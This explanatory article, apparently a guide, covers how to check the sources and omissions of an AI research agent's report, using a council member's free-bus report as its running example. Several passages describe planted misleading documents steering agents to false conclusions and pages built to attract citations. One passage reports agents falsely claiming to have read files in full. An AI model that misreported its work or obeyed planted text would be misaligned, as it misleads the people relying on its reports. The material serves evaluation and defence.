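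Judging a source by its site also misses bad pages on good sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, ran cited pages through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged pages on earth.gov, on a United Nations climate site and in the US government's archive of biomedical papers. The flagged pages may be sound, but the government did not necessarily write or check them. A reader can learn from an archive's address who stores a paper, but the paper's authors and journal matter much more.

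### How agents choose what to cite

When several pages support the same fact, the agent must choose which one to cite on some other basis. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether presentation affects that choice. They had a GPT-5.4 agent research everyday questions and saved everything it read. From this they picked 113 pairs of pages that had come up in the same search and appeared to support the same fact. A human reviewer later confirmed that both pages supported the fact in 103 of the pairs.

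Selvam and Ghosh then had another model rewrite one page of each pair in two ways, as continuous prose and as structured text with headings, lists or tables. Both versions had to contain the same facts and be similar in length. The agent wrote its final answer again from the saved material, which now included one version or the other. The researchers also swapped the positions of the two pages in the search results.

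The structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the prose version (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). The answers had no more citations overall, and the rival page lost almost none, so the extra citations probably replaced citations to other pages. Structure had no clear effect on whether the agent cited the page at all (an estimated increase of 4.5 percentage points, interval −1.4 to 10.4).

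A page's position in the search results affected whether the agent cited it less than it first appeared to. In the original searches, the agent cited 85% of the pages in first place and 43% of those in fifth. Moving a page above its rival raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment, but had no effect in a second set of 56 pairs. Much of the original gap is probably because search engines tend to put more relevant pages first.

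The experiment used one agent and one search service, and the two versions differed somewhat in wording as well as layout. When the researchers changed only the layout, by putting the sentences of the prose version into a list, the results were inconsistent. Still, the council member should not assume that a page the bus report cites eight times is better evidence than a page it cites once, because the first page may just have clearer headings.

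Repetition can sway models as well. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight (downloadable) models two tables, each attributed to an invented source, that disagreed about a fictional person or thing. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. But when the researchers showed a social media account's table twice, all 13 models came to prefer its version to the government's.

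The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. When the researchers named two social media accounts above a single table, the models mostly kept to the government's version. A careful reader would give some weight to a second source but none to a repeat of the same text. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. These were fairly small models choosing between two answers without step-by-step reasoning, so current research agents may do better. Still, an agent that finds the Millbrook figure on six pages could become more confident for no good reason.

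### What kinds of pages AI search cites

Most broad measurements of source quality cover search summaries and chatbots, which answer shorter questions than research agents do. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 of Google's search summaries in March and April 2026. The cited sites averaged 0.73 on a 0-to-1 credibility scale, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. Social media and similar platforms accounted for 14% of the cited links and 50% of the ordinary ones.

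The comparison changes for someone who reads only the top search result, which averaged 0.78, slightly better than the 0.74 for the summaries' sources on the same searches. Also, about half of the searches were about sport, because the researchers used trending queries.

An earlier study, *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), found that Google's summaries cited less credible sources than ordinary search did. It used a different credibility scale, but Xu and colleagues still got their original result when they used that scale. The choice of searches, or changes at Google between the two studies, may better explain why the studies disagree.

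Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They could extract text from 19,154 of the cited pages, and a detector classified 16% of these as AI-written. The share was about 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. These percentages don't all seem to have the same denominator, so only the large differences are reliable.

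The true overall share of AI-written pages among those cited could be higher, because the detector missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written cited pages, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate assumes that all 105 articles were AI-written and that the detector never flags recent human writing by mistake. It flagged none of the 200 older human texts it was tested on.

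AI-written text can be accurate, and an expert may have checked it, but such a page can look like an independent source to a research agent when it only restates others. For example, factually.co, a site with 28 flagged pages, is by its own description an AI-powered research tool that is not perfect. If an agent cites it, the council member has to look for mistakes in both the agent's work and the other system's summary.

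Some publishers write specifically to be cited. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that post AI-written "best" lists and rank themselves first. If headings and tables attract citations, as Selvam and Ghosh found, a company can add them without improving its evidence. Neither paper measures how often publishers do this. If the bus report cites a page titled "The five best fare-free transport consultants", someone should check who owns the site.

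### What one misleading document can do

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted documents often led agents to adopt false conclusions. The experiment examined what makes such documents persuasive and whether agents can resist them, but it didn't estimate how often agents encounter them.

Agents adopted the false conclusion more often when the planted documents looked authoritative. With three planted documents, they adopted it in 61% of cases on average when the documents seemed to come from highly authoritative institutions, and in 46% when they seemed to come from minor ones. Documents that looked like research papers were more persuasive than those that looked like social media posts. Google's agent adopted the false conclusion in 54% of cases with high-authority documents and 8% with low-authority ones. However, the researchers had to give Google's agent the documents as local files,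 and an agent may reasonably trust a user's files more than a stranger's web page.

Extra documents made little difference for the open-source agents. The average rate was 54.7% with one document, 61% with three and 58.3% with five. This seems to conflict with the repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues found. One possible reason is that their models always saw a competing version of the fact. Some of the false conclusions here were about things that don't exist, and people rarely point out on the web that something doesn't exist.

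Five models with search access had each judged every planted document misleading when they examined it in isolation. Three of those models also powered the agents that later adopted the documents' conclusions. The researchers had discarded any document that a model still accepted after revision, so the test doesn't measure how well models spot false documents in general. But it does show that a model can recognize a document as false when that is its only task and still rely on it during a long project. The council member could therefore give a doubtful source to a model in a new conversation and ask what independent evidence confirms it.

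Asking the agent to be careful is less dependable. The researchers tried telling the agent to verify evidence, having a second agent check the finished report, and doing both. On one open-source system, the two measures together reduced adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 15–62%. With one model, using both worked worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated material as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

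### Approved lists or open search

An allow-list restricts an agent to sites that someone has approved in advance. It would keep out the consultancy's leaflet and most pages written to attract citations. It would also keep out a document that only looks authoritative, because the list checks the site's actual address. It would still let in the Millbrook press release if an approved newspaper reprinted it.

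The data from Allaham and Diakopoulos give a rough idea of how much a strict list of approved domains would exclude. The 25 most-cited domains in their study contained only 3% of the AI-written pages, so restricting the chatbots to those domains would have removed nearly all such pages, but also 76% of all citations. Popularity is also a poor basis for approval, since the 25 include Reddit and YouTube.

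For the bus report, a list of national institutions and major newspapers would exclude the most useful evidence, including Eastmere's council papers, the local paper that reported on overcrowding, and a new evaluation on a small university's website. It could also exclude a drivers' union that disputes the official figures. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the institutional view. Excluding such critics makes the sources look more unanimous than they are and can leave more evidence out of the report.

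A better arrangement is to search openly but set a higher standard for the ten claims that decide the vote. Each should rest on a primary document, or on at least two sources with independent origins, each from a publisher in a position to know. If the agent allows it, the council member can also run the question twice, once on approved sites only and once without restrictions. If a conclusion differs between the two runs, they should trace the sources responsible by hand, since the open search may have found a sales leaflet or the only evaluation in which passengers were asked how they used to travel.

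## Finding what the report left out

The checks described so far all start from something in the bus report, such as a claim, a link or a cited page, so none of them leads the council member to the evaluation the agent left out, in which car traffic hardly changed.

If nobody had carried out that evaluation, the report would contain the same 200 claims and 60 sources, and a checker that saw only those would reach the same verdict. Checking citations therefore can't distinguish a report that covers all the evidence from one that omits the best of it, unless a cited page happens to mention the missing study.

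In *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 AI-written reports on possible venture capital investments. The sources fully supported 84% of the claims and at least partly supported 93%. But the reviewers also found nine material issues that the reports never mentioned, and no score based on the 240 claims could have reflected them.

Most of what a report leaves out doesn't matter, so the omissions worth looking for are those that would change the reader's conclusion.

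### How evidence goes missing

Evidence can drop out at four points, and each calls for a different test.

| What happened | In the bus report | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never retrieved the evidence | No query asked how new passengers used to travel | A separate search, or a candidate pool (a set of documents fixed in advance) |
| The agent retrieved it but didn't open it | The evaluation was seventh in the search results, and the agent opened three pages | A log of search results, compared with a log of opened pages |
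| The agent read it but didn't report it | The agent's notes mention the evaluation, and the report doesn't | The opened pages and notes, compared with the report |
| The agent reported it without its qualifier | The report gives Eastmere's 21% rise but not the new routes | The whole cited source, read for limits as well as support |

A log can't list documents that the agent never found, so detecting the first cause requires a comparison with something outside the agent's search. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a comparison from Wikipedia. It starts from a topic, follows links to related articles, and turns each link into a fact that a report might cover. The agents received only a broad research question. Across 144 questions, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 57% on a measure that combines how many directions a report covers with how far it follows each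 one.

More searching may help. On 24 of these questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45% in software that ran about ten searches per question, and 57% in software that ran about 134. The software that searched more also wrote reports five times as long, so part of the gain could come from reporting more of what it found.

An agent may also stop searching because it has found something that looks like an answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this by adding one plausible document that directly states a false answer, while leaving the truthful records and the search tool unchanged. Agents did not consistently check the records after finding that document. In the bus report, an agent could stop at a press release that states how many new passengers used to drive, without opening any survey tables.

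To find unopened pages, a developer needs a record of what the agent read, because the agent's own account may be wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares such a record with the agent's account. A program records which files' contents reached the agent, and a judge model reads the agent's final work. If the agent missed some files, the judge decides whether it admitted the gap, kept quiet about it, or falsely claimed to have read files in full. Reading selectively can be sensible, but the agent should disclose it.

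Agents also leave out much of what they retrieve. Huang and colleagues scored the material that seven models had retrieved for 24 questions, then scored the finished reports in the same way. The reports did not fully cover 47% of the facts that the retrieved material fully covered. Facts further from the main topic were more likely to disappear. Qwen3.8 Max, which kept the most overall, retained 88% of the facts one link away from the topic and 46% of those three links away. Many of the missing facts were minor, and a short report has to drop some, so the 47% includes harmless omissions. But the most important fact for the council member could easily be a few links away from bus fares.

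Such gaps can look natural. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) constructs an example by altering the reasoning of an agent that had found a review and a study reporting that more stimulating surroundings reduced signs of inflammation in mice. The altered version omits these findings and contains a remark that the search mostly returned studies of ordinary ageing. A reader who saw only this version would assume that there was little evidence to report.

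How much each cause contributes depends on what the agent can search. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests agents that investigate computer break-ins. When the agents had a narrower set of security logs, their citations no longer fully supported some of the attackers' actions. In 73% of these cases, the agents' queries hadn't returned enough evidence. In the other 27%, the queries had returned enough evidence, but the agents didn't cite it. Under a different restriction on the logs, that second share was 56%, so a developer who responded to every gap by adding searches would have fixed the wrong component more than half the time.

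Readers can't tell from a wrong answer alone why the agent got it wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents. Accuracy was 4 to 18 percentage points lower when the models had the whole collection than when they had only the documents they needed. The models may have missed the right document, received only part of it or misread it, and the experiment does not establish which was most common. The accuracy drops are also not directly comparable across models, because Anthropic's Fable 5 had to give 55% of its answers after its search budget ran out, compared with 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol and almost none for the others.

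A missing qualifier is the only kind of omission that a reader can find in the cited pages, but the reader has to look beyond the passage that supports the claim. Singha Roy and colleagues give the example of a report that concluded that a newer way of generating images looked more promising than the design behind Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. A paper it cited did report beating a version of Stable Diffusion in a comparison judged by people, but a table in the same paper showed Stable Diffusion scoring higher on another test. A reader checking only whether the paper supported the claim would probably have stopped at the first result.

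### Asking a model what is missing

One way to look for omissions is to give a language model the sources and the report and ask what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made flawed copies of accurate notes by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one. LLM judges of eight different designs then scored the notes against the consultation transcript.

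When a note contained added or altered facts, the judges scored it below the accurate one in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design. When facts had been removed, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes did not improve the judges enough to be useful. In a separate experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems to be specific to models.

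According to Fox and colleagues, models miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to examine. To address this, they had the model list the facts that the transcript establishes and then look for each one in the note. A version that did this in a single model call detected 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the accurate ones. A version with separate steps detected 25% and wrongly flagged 3%, and its flags named the missing fact. Both versions missed most omissions, and they did worst when the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

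The council member can use the same approach on the sources behind the ten decisive claims. For the Eastmere evaluation, the model would list every finding relevant to free buses, including the new routes and how passengers used to travel, and then check whether the report mentions each one. This requires no logs, but it works only for documents the council member already has. Unlike a doctor's transcript, which contains the whole consultation, the 60 cited sources are only the part of the evidence the agent chose.

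### Correcting for a one-sided search

The pages an agent reads are a poor sample of the evidence, because what it finds early affects what it looks for later. If the agent first reads that free buses reduced traffic, it may search for similar successes, open pages that support the claim, and stop before it finds one that contradicts it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Search Shapes Conclusions* and tried to correct for it.

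Researchers ran Open Deep Research, a public research agent, on 36 debate questions. They replaced its web search with a fixed collection of documents and ran it in pairs. Both runs in a pair began with the same query, but one search tool ranked supporting documents first and the other opposing documents. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs had produced different queries. The researchers reused the model's stored response whenever it received identical input, so the queries must have diverged because of what the agent had read.

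Xiao and colleagues score each document from −1 to 1 according to which side of the question its evidence supports. Their target is the average score of the whole candidate pool. The obvious estimate is the average score of the documents the agent read, which is misleading if the agent preferred one side. Their method, called CESS, works in three steps:

1. Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool, and CESS takes the average of these predictions.
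2. For each document the agent reads, CESS calculates how far the prediction was off. It gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to choose.
3. Because a few unusual documents can distort this correction, CESS applies only part of it.

The first two steps give this formula:

estimate = average prediction + (1 ÷ K) × sum of [(actual score − predicted score) ÷ (N × p × s)]

N is the number of documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of search rounds. For each document read, p is the probability that the agent would choose it at that point, and s is the probability that the search would last that long.

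A small example shows why the weights work. Suppose the pool has ten evaluations, five supporting the claim that free buses cut car traffic (+1) and five opposing it (−1), so the average score is 0. The agent reads only one, with a 16% chance of choosing each supporting evaluation and a 4% chance of choosing each opposing one. It therefore reads a supporting evaluation 80% of the time, and the expected score of what it reads is 0.6.

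If every predicted score is 0, the formula divides the actual score by 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 for a supporting evaluation and by 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 for an opposing one. A supporting evaluation then counts as 0.625 and an opposing one as −2.5. The expected result is 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which is correct. But in any single run the estimate is either 0.625 or −2.5, and −2.5 is outside the scale. CESS therefore applies only part of the correction and limits the result to the range from −1 to 1.

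The main test used 200 questions from systematic reviews of medical research, with 3,169 studies in their candidate pools. Two language models each ran four rounds of searching. Averaging the documents read gave an average error of 0.174, which CESS reduced by 9.2%, to 0.158. Applying the full correction raised the error to 0.189, so the third step is needed. The scores record only whether a study reported an increase or a decrease in an outcome, not how large or beneficial the change was.

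On the public agent, CESS reduced the error by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229, but that figure covers only the first two documents the agent chose in each run, which are too few for a reliable average. The predictions alone, which ignore everything the agent read, had an error of 0.240, so nearly all of the improvement came from having a prediction for the whole pool rather than from correcting the agent's choices. A separate test with up to ten rounds included a simpler method, which moved the average of the documents read towards the typical answer to other questions. It had a lower error than CESS (0.243 against 0.310), but its estimates depended more on the order of the search results.

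CESS also doesn't measure how biased a search was. If it works perfectly, a search that favoured supporters and one that favoured opponents will produce the same corrected estimate. To measure the difference between such searches, Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 more, changing how the agent chose documents, how it decided to stop, or both. The effect of changing how it chose documents was moderately consistent across repeated runs, but the effect of changing how it decided to stop was not. A developer who wants to know whether an agent's search method skews what it reads has to change the method and run the agent again.

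CESS is hard to use outside an experiment, mainly because it needs a fixed candidate pool and a logged probability for every choice. Nobody can list every page on the open web relevant to free buses, and someone who has only the finished report can't work out how likely the agent was to open a different page. A developer could apply the method to a saved collection of transport studies, but would also have to decide how much weight to give each document. If all documents counted equally, six copies of the Millbrook press release would outweigh five original evaluations.

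### When some evidence is out of reach

If the agent could never have opened some of the documents, no weighting can recover what they contain, and the average for the whole pool can only be narrowed to a range. Suppose 20% of the pool is out of reach, perhaps behind a paywall, and the reachable documents average 0.5. If every document's value lies between 0 and 1, the average for the whole pool is between 0.4 and 0.6.

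- If every unreachable document scores −1, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2.
- If every unreachable document scores 1, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

The true average must lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so the evidence favours the claim even in the worst case. If the average of the reachable documents stayed the same but a third of the pool were out of reach, the worst case would fall to 0. With more than a third out of reach, the missing documents could reverse the conclusion.

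The range can be too wide to help because it makes no assumptions about the missing documents. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The range contained the true value in all 16,000 cases but covered about 96% of the scale on average.

### Balancing the two sides

A different approach is to control what the agent reads before it writes. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, studied 210 contested questions that, in their view, have no single widely accepted answer. They added one-sided documents to the collection that a system searches. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources.

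The added documents still changed the answers. The researchers scored each answer 1 if it supported the proposition, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it opposed it. When the added documents averaged 19% of the documents on each topic, the average score was 0.37 with supporting documents and −0.33 with opposing ones. An answer can therefore cite accurate sources and still be one-sided. The DeepTRACE audit also looked for this fault in answers to debate questions.

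To counter this, Yang and colleagues added a step between the search and the writing. A small model labels each document as supporting, opposing or neutral, and a program passes two supporting, two opposing and one neutral document to the writing model. They also instructed the writing model to weigh the best evidence on each side. With both measures, the average scores were about 0.02 in either case. The instruction alone left them at 0.26 and −0.29, since a model can't weigh evidence it hasn't received.

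Choosing documents that differ from each other is not an adequate substitute for the two-two-one rule, because five documents can use different arguments and still all agree. A common method that avoids similar texts selected fewer of the added opposing documents than the rule did, but the answers still leaned further towards the opposing side.

The rule risks creating false balance. Suppose 18 sound evaluations find that free buses hardly affected car traffic, and two find that traffic fell. The rule would give the writer two of each, and the council member would read that the evidence is divided. On Xiao and colleagues' scale, the full pool would average −0.8, but the writer's four evaluations would average 0. Yang and colleagues built their method for questions of value and policy, such as whether public transport ought to be free, and under their measure of success, an average of 0 is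 ideal. The method is a poor fit for a factual question such as what happened to car traffic.

For factual questions, balancing the search makes more sense than balancing the conclusion. The agent should look equally hard for evidence on both sides, then report how many independent studies it found on each side and how good they are. If it finds 18 studies on one side and two on the other, the report should give those numbers.

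### Looking for omissions without logs

The council member has only the finished report, but can still look for missing evidence on the ten claims that decide the vote. The first method is to search for the opposite conclusion. For example, the report claims that free buses take cars off the road. If that is wrong, the new passengers did not switch from driving, so the council member can search for evaluations that report whether they used to walk, cycle or stay at home. Searches work better when they describe the evidence and use researchers' terms, such as "modal shift" for a change in how people travel. Searching for "free buses don't work" will mostly turn up opinion pieces.

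A search will turn up disagreement with almost any claim, so the council member should decide in advance how many results to check, such as the first 20 for each of three queries. They should check any contrary page as carefully as the report's own sources. One sound evaluation that contradicts the claim matters more than many opinion columns.

An independent systematic review, if one exists, offers a better comparison. It searches for all the research on a question by a stated method and lists the studies it includes, so the council member can compare that list with the report's sources. If the review lists 15 evaluations of free buses and the bus report cites four of them, the council member should look at what the other 11 found. If all four cited evaluations report less car traffic and nine of the other 11 report no change, the agent's selection has misrepresented the evidence. If the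 other 11 have much the same results as the four, the omission hardly matters.

A review may also miss the latest studies because it predates them, or council papers because its rules exclude them. If the bus report cites the review and summarizes it accurately, the individual studies aren't really missing.

The council member can also put the same question to a second research agent, preferably from another company and with a different search engine. The second agent shouldn't see the first report, or it may follow the same leads. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote about the history of the movement against alcohol. Their reports scored 39% and 42% on coverage but emphasized quite different parts of the subject, and someone who read only one would have had no sign of what the other had found.

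When two agents disagree, the council member can see which specific sources to check. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both agents may have read the same top results and missed the same evaluation.

### Estimating how many studies are missing

Comparing two searches can also indicate how much both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

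Suppose the first search finds 24 relevant studies of free buses, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first search's 24 studies, or half. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 20 studies are half of the total, so there are about 40:

24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40

Together the searches found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different studies, so both missed about eight of the estimated 40. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The usual formula for the margin of error gives a total of about 32 to 48 studies, so the two searches may have missed anywhere from none to 16.

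The calculation requires both searches to use the same definition of a relevant study and to count each study once, however many pages describe it. It also assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a study on the first list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. Research agents often break this assumption because similar search tools tend to return the same well-known studies, which makes the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low. If the first search found 24 studies and the second found 20, of which 18 were already on the first list, the formula would give about 27 studies in all, of which the searches had found 26. The evidence would look almost complete even if the lists overlapped mainly because the search tools were similar.

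The estimate leaves out studies that neither tool can reach. If another 20 evaluations exist only in council archives that no search engine covers, the estimate from the first pair of searches would still be about 40. The second search should therefore use a different route, such as a library database or the reference lists of known studies. The search for the opposite conclusion described above should not serve as the second search, because it deliberately looks for different studies. It will overlap too little with the first search, which makes the estimate too high.

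Capture–recapture doesn't show what the missing studies found, but the council member can combine its estimate with the range calculated earlier. Eight missing studies out of 40 is 20%. If the 32 known studies average 0.5 in favour of the claim that free buses cut car traffic, the average for all 40 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the conclusion holds. If the true total is 48, a third of the studies are missing, and in the worst case they would cancel out the evidence in favour. Before relying on the claim, the council member would do well to ask a transport researcher which evaluations are missing from the list.

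## How many claims a person should check, and which

The council member could spend weeks on the bus report, opening all 60 sources, tracing figures to their origins and searching for missing evaluations. But they probably have only a day or two before the vote, so they need to decide which claims to check against their sources and when to stop.

### When a check is worth its cost

The earlier rule for when to open a source fits in one line. Checking a claim makes sense if

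p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one, L is the loss the reader avoids by catching it, and c is what the check requires, mostly time.

If an unsupported claim counts as wrong, the council member can start with p at 25%, the share of the report's cited claims assumed earlier to be unsupported. After the automated check, p rises to 65% for a flagged claim and falls to about 6% for one that passed. d depends on the kind of check. Reading the cited passage will usually expose a miscopied number, but not a number that is wrong in the source. L is easy to overestimate because it includes only what a correction would save. Even on a serious subject, L is zero if the council member would vote the same way whatever the check found.

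The claim about what share of new passengers used to drive is decisive. Suppose free buses would waste $500,000 a year if most new passengers used to walk or cycle, and that learning this has a 5% chance of changing the council's decision. L is $25,000 for the first year alone. With p at 25% and d at 60%, the check is worth $3,750. Four minutes of checking at $45 an hour costs $3, and even a full day would cost less than the check is worth.

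A claim about the year a foreign town abolished fares is trivial. With the same p, a d of 90% and an L of perhaps $1 for embarrassment, checking it is worth 23 cents, less than the $3 it costs. These values of L are guesses, but the two checks differ in value by a factor of more than 10,000, so their order would stay the same even if the guesses were very bad.

The formula leaves out the harm a check can do. A hurried reader may reject a sound claim because they looked at the wrong table. Such mistakes matter most when few of the claims are wrong, as do the automated checker's false alarms.

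Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove a more general version of the rule. Their system has a fallible check that takes little effort and a more demanding one that they treat as always right. It can accept an item, reject it or run the demanding check, and the best policy minimizes the expected loss from errors and checking effort. If the easier check's scores are calibrated, so that 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 are right, the best policy has two cut-offs. The system rejects items that score below the lower cut-off, accepts those that score above the higher one and runs the demanding check only on those in between.

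Readers easily overlook that they can reject a claim without checking it. If the checker flags a claim about the history of Eastmere's trams and nothing depends on the claim, the council member can ignore it.

In an experiment with small Sudoku puzzles, a model solved 44.2% of the puzzles when every step went through the resource-intensive check, which was used 5.3 times per puzzle. With the selective method, it solved 43.1% and used 2.9 of these checks per puzzle. The method saved less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the quick scores were less decisive. Human checkers also make mistakes, so the savings for a person reading sources could be smaller or larger.

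### How long a check takes

A reader can reasonably plan on four minutes to check a claim whose evidence is at hand. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people an article about the film industry, the dataset behind it, and a browser tool with an automatic checker, a chatbot, a table viewer and a chart builder. Participants reached an average of 6.0 verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict, including time spent reading the article and finding claims. But they didn't have to look for the data, and most had plenty of experience with charts.

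Simple claims from short texts take far less time to check. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three wildlife articles, and deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and another saw an explanation from a model instructed to justify the answer.

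| What people could read | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. Overall accuracy differed little between the groups, because people who read explanations accepted nearly everything and most of the answers were correct, but the difference is large for someone looking for errors. At these speeds, an hour of checking would catch about 26 errors with the paragraphs and about 17 with either the whole article or the explanations, so the explanations made people faster than the whole article did without helping them catch more errors per hour.

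People did well with the paragraphs here, which is one reason to store the passage behind each claim. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people were somewhat more accurate with the whole text, though chance could explain the difference.

Technical claims can take much longer to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people verify claims in AI research reports against the wider scientific literature. Experts spent more than 400 hours on its 944 claims, including repeat checks, which is at least 25 minutes per claim. The council member can expect to spend a similar time tracing a decisive figure to its primary document, and four minutes when only comparing a claim with a page that opens.

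### What checking everything costs

Clinical trial monitors have long compared trial data with patients' medical records, a practice called source data verification. According to *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, estimates of its share of trial costs range from 25% to 40%.

A trial of COVID-19 treatments provided an unusually clear test of what extensive checking achieves. Its organizers relied on a short daily checklist and central monitoring while enrolling patients, but one of the funders later required extensive verification. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that checkers reviewed the records of 333 of the 1,111 patients and changed 1,234 of 340,532 data fields, or 0.36%. They moved the recorded day of recovery in nine cases and found two additional adverse events. None of the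 trial's conclusions changed. The verification took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly 50 hours and $5,000 per changed field.

Some of the authors work for the sponsor or helped run the trial, so they have an interest in showing that their system worked. But *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* reached a similar conclusion about an academic trial. Full verification was slow and expensive and did not change the main conclusions, although it found extra scan data that affected a secondary result.

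The records in these trials were already very accurate, so p was tiny, and the results don't show that checking everything is always wasteful. In the bus report, where one cited claim in four lacks support, a reader who recognized every error would find one every 16 minutes on average. Checking all 160 cited claims would take 640 minutes, or nearly 11 hours. That is too long for most readers but not absurd for a decision that costs $2 million a year.

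### What a random sample can show

A reader can estimate how reliable the whole report is by checking a random sample of its claims. If 10% of the claims are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all right is 0.9 to the power of n. For 29 claims this is 4.7%, so a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong claim. In a report with 160 cited claims, the chance rises to about 97%, because the reader never draws the same claim twice.

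If a reader checks 60 random claims and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 5%, because a 5% rate would produce that result only 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60). A shortcut called the rule of three estimates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of clean checks. The limit is about 10% after 30 clean checks and 1% after 300.

Finding an error takes far fewer checks than measuring the error rate. A reader who finds three errors in 30 claims would estimate a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Checking 30 claims is therefore enough to distinguish a terrible report from a decent one, but not to make much finer distinctions.

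The sample must be random for any of this to hold. The council member should number the claims and let a program choose, since people tend to pick claims near the beginning or those with easy links. Checking ten claims that cite one long source takes less time than checking ten that cite different sources, but it reveals less about the report because claims from the same source often share the same fault.

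These figures also assume that the reader recognizes every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, a true error rate of 10% looks like 6%, and they need 49 checks instead of 29 for a 95% chance of noticing at least one. Finding no errors in 60 checks would then put the true rate below about 8% rather than 5%.

### Choosing claims by importance and risk

A random sample is as likely to include a minor claim, such as the year of a foreign town's fare reform, as a decisive one, such as the share of passengers who used to drive. If the council member randomly draws 30 of the bus report's 200 claims, the sample will include only one or two of the ten decisive claims on average, and it has almost a one in five chance of including none.

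Huang and colleagues instead choose claims by importance and risk. They score importance from 5, for a claim without which the report's main conclusion would fail, down to 1, for an irrelevant claim. In their example, 40% of the checks go to level 5, 35% to level 4, 20% to level 3, 5% to level 2 and none to level 1. Within each level, claims that an automated checker rates as doubtful are more likely to be selected. If a level has too few claims, its unused checks go to other levels. With 40 checks for the bus report, level 5 would get 16, enough to cover all ten decisive claims and leave six checks for less important ones.

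A sample of this kind makes the report look worse than it is, because it deliberately overrepresents doubtful claims. To estimate the overall error rate, the reader has to correct for this, as the CESS method does for a one-sided search. If flagged claims were three times as likely as others to enter the sample, each flagged claim should count a third as much as an unflagged one.

Clinical researchers also sort data by the harm an error could do. *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* describes a trial that classed patients' consent, adverse events and the main outcome as high risk, secondary outcomes as medium risk, and everything else as low risk. But in *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, monitors feared that limited visits would make them miss systematic errors. A research agent could also make a systematic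 error, such as reporting the year of a web page as the year of its data. This would hardly matter in any one minor claim, but if the agent repeats the error throughout the report, it will probably affect a decisive claim too.

A sound plan is to check the claims that matter most to the decision, along with a random sample of the others. Checking the important claims can catch errors that would change the decision, and the sample helps show how far to trust the remaining claims. Financial auditors often work this way, examining every item above a certain value and sampling the rest.

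Random checks are also the only way to notice that the automated checker has started to miss errors. Kiyani and colleagues point out that if a system never sends the items it confidently accepts to a more resource-intensive check, it gets no feedback on them and can keep accepting bad ones indefinitely. Their method therefore sends a small random share of these items to that check.

### A plan for the bus report

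The automated checker flagged 52 of the 160 cited claims and passed the other 108, six of which lack support. The council member, who doesn't know how many unsupported claims passed, reads all 52 flagged claims and a random 30 of those that passed. At four minutes each, these 82 checks take 328 minutes, about half the time needed to check all 160.

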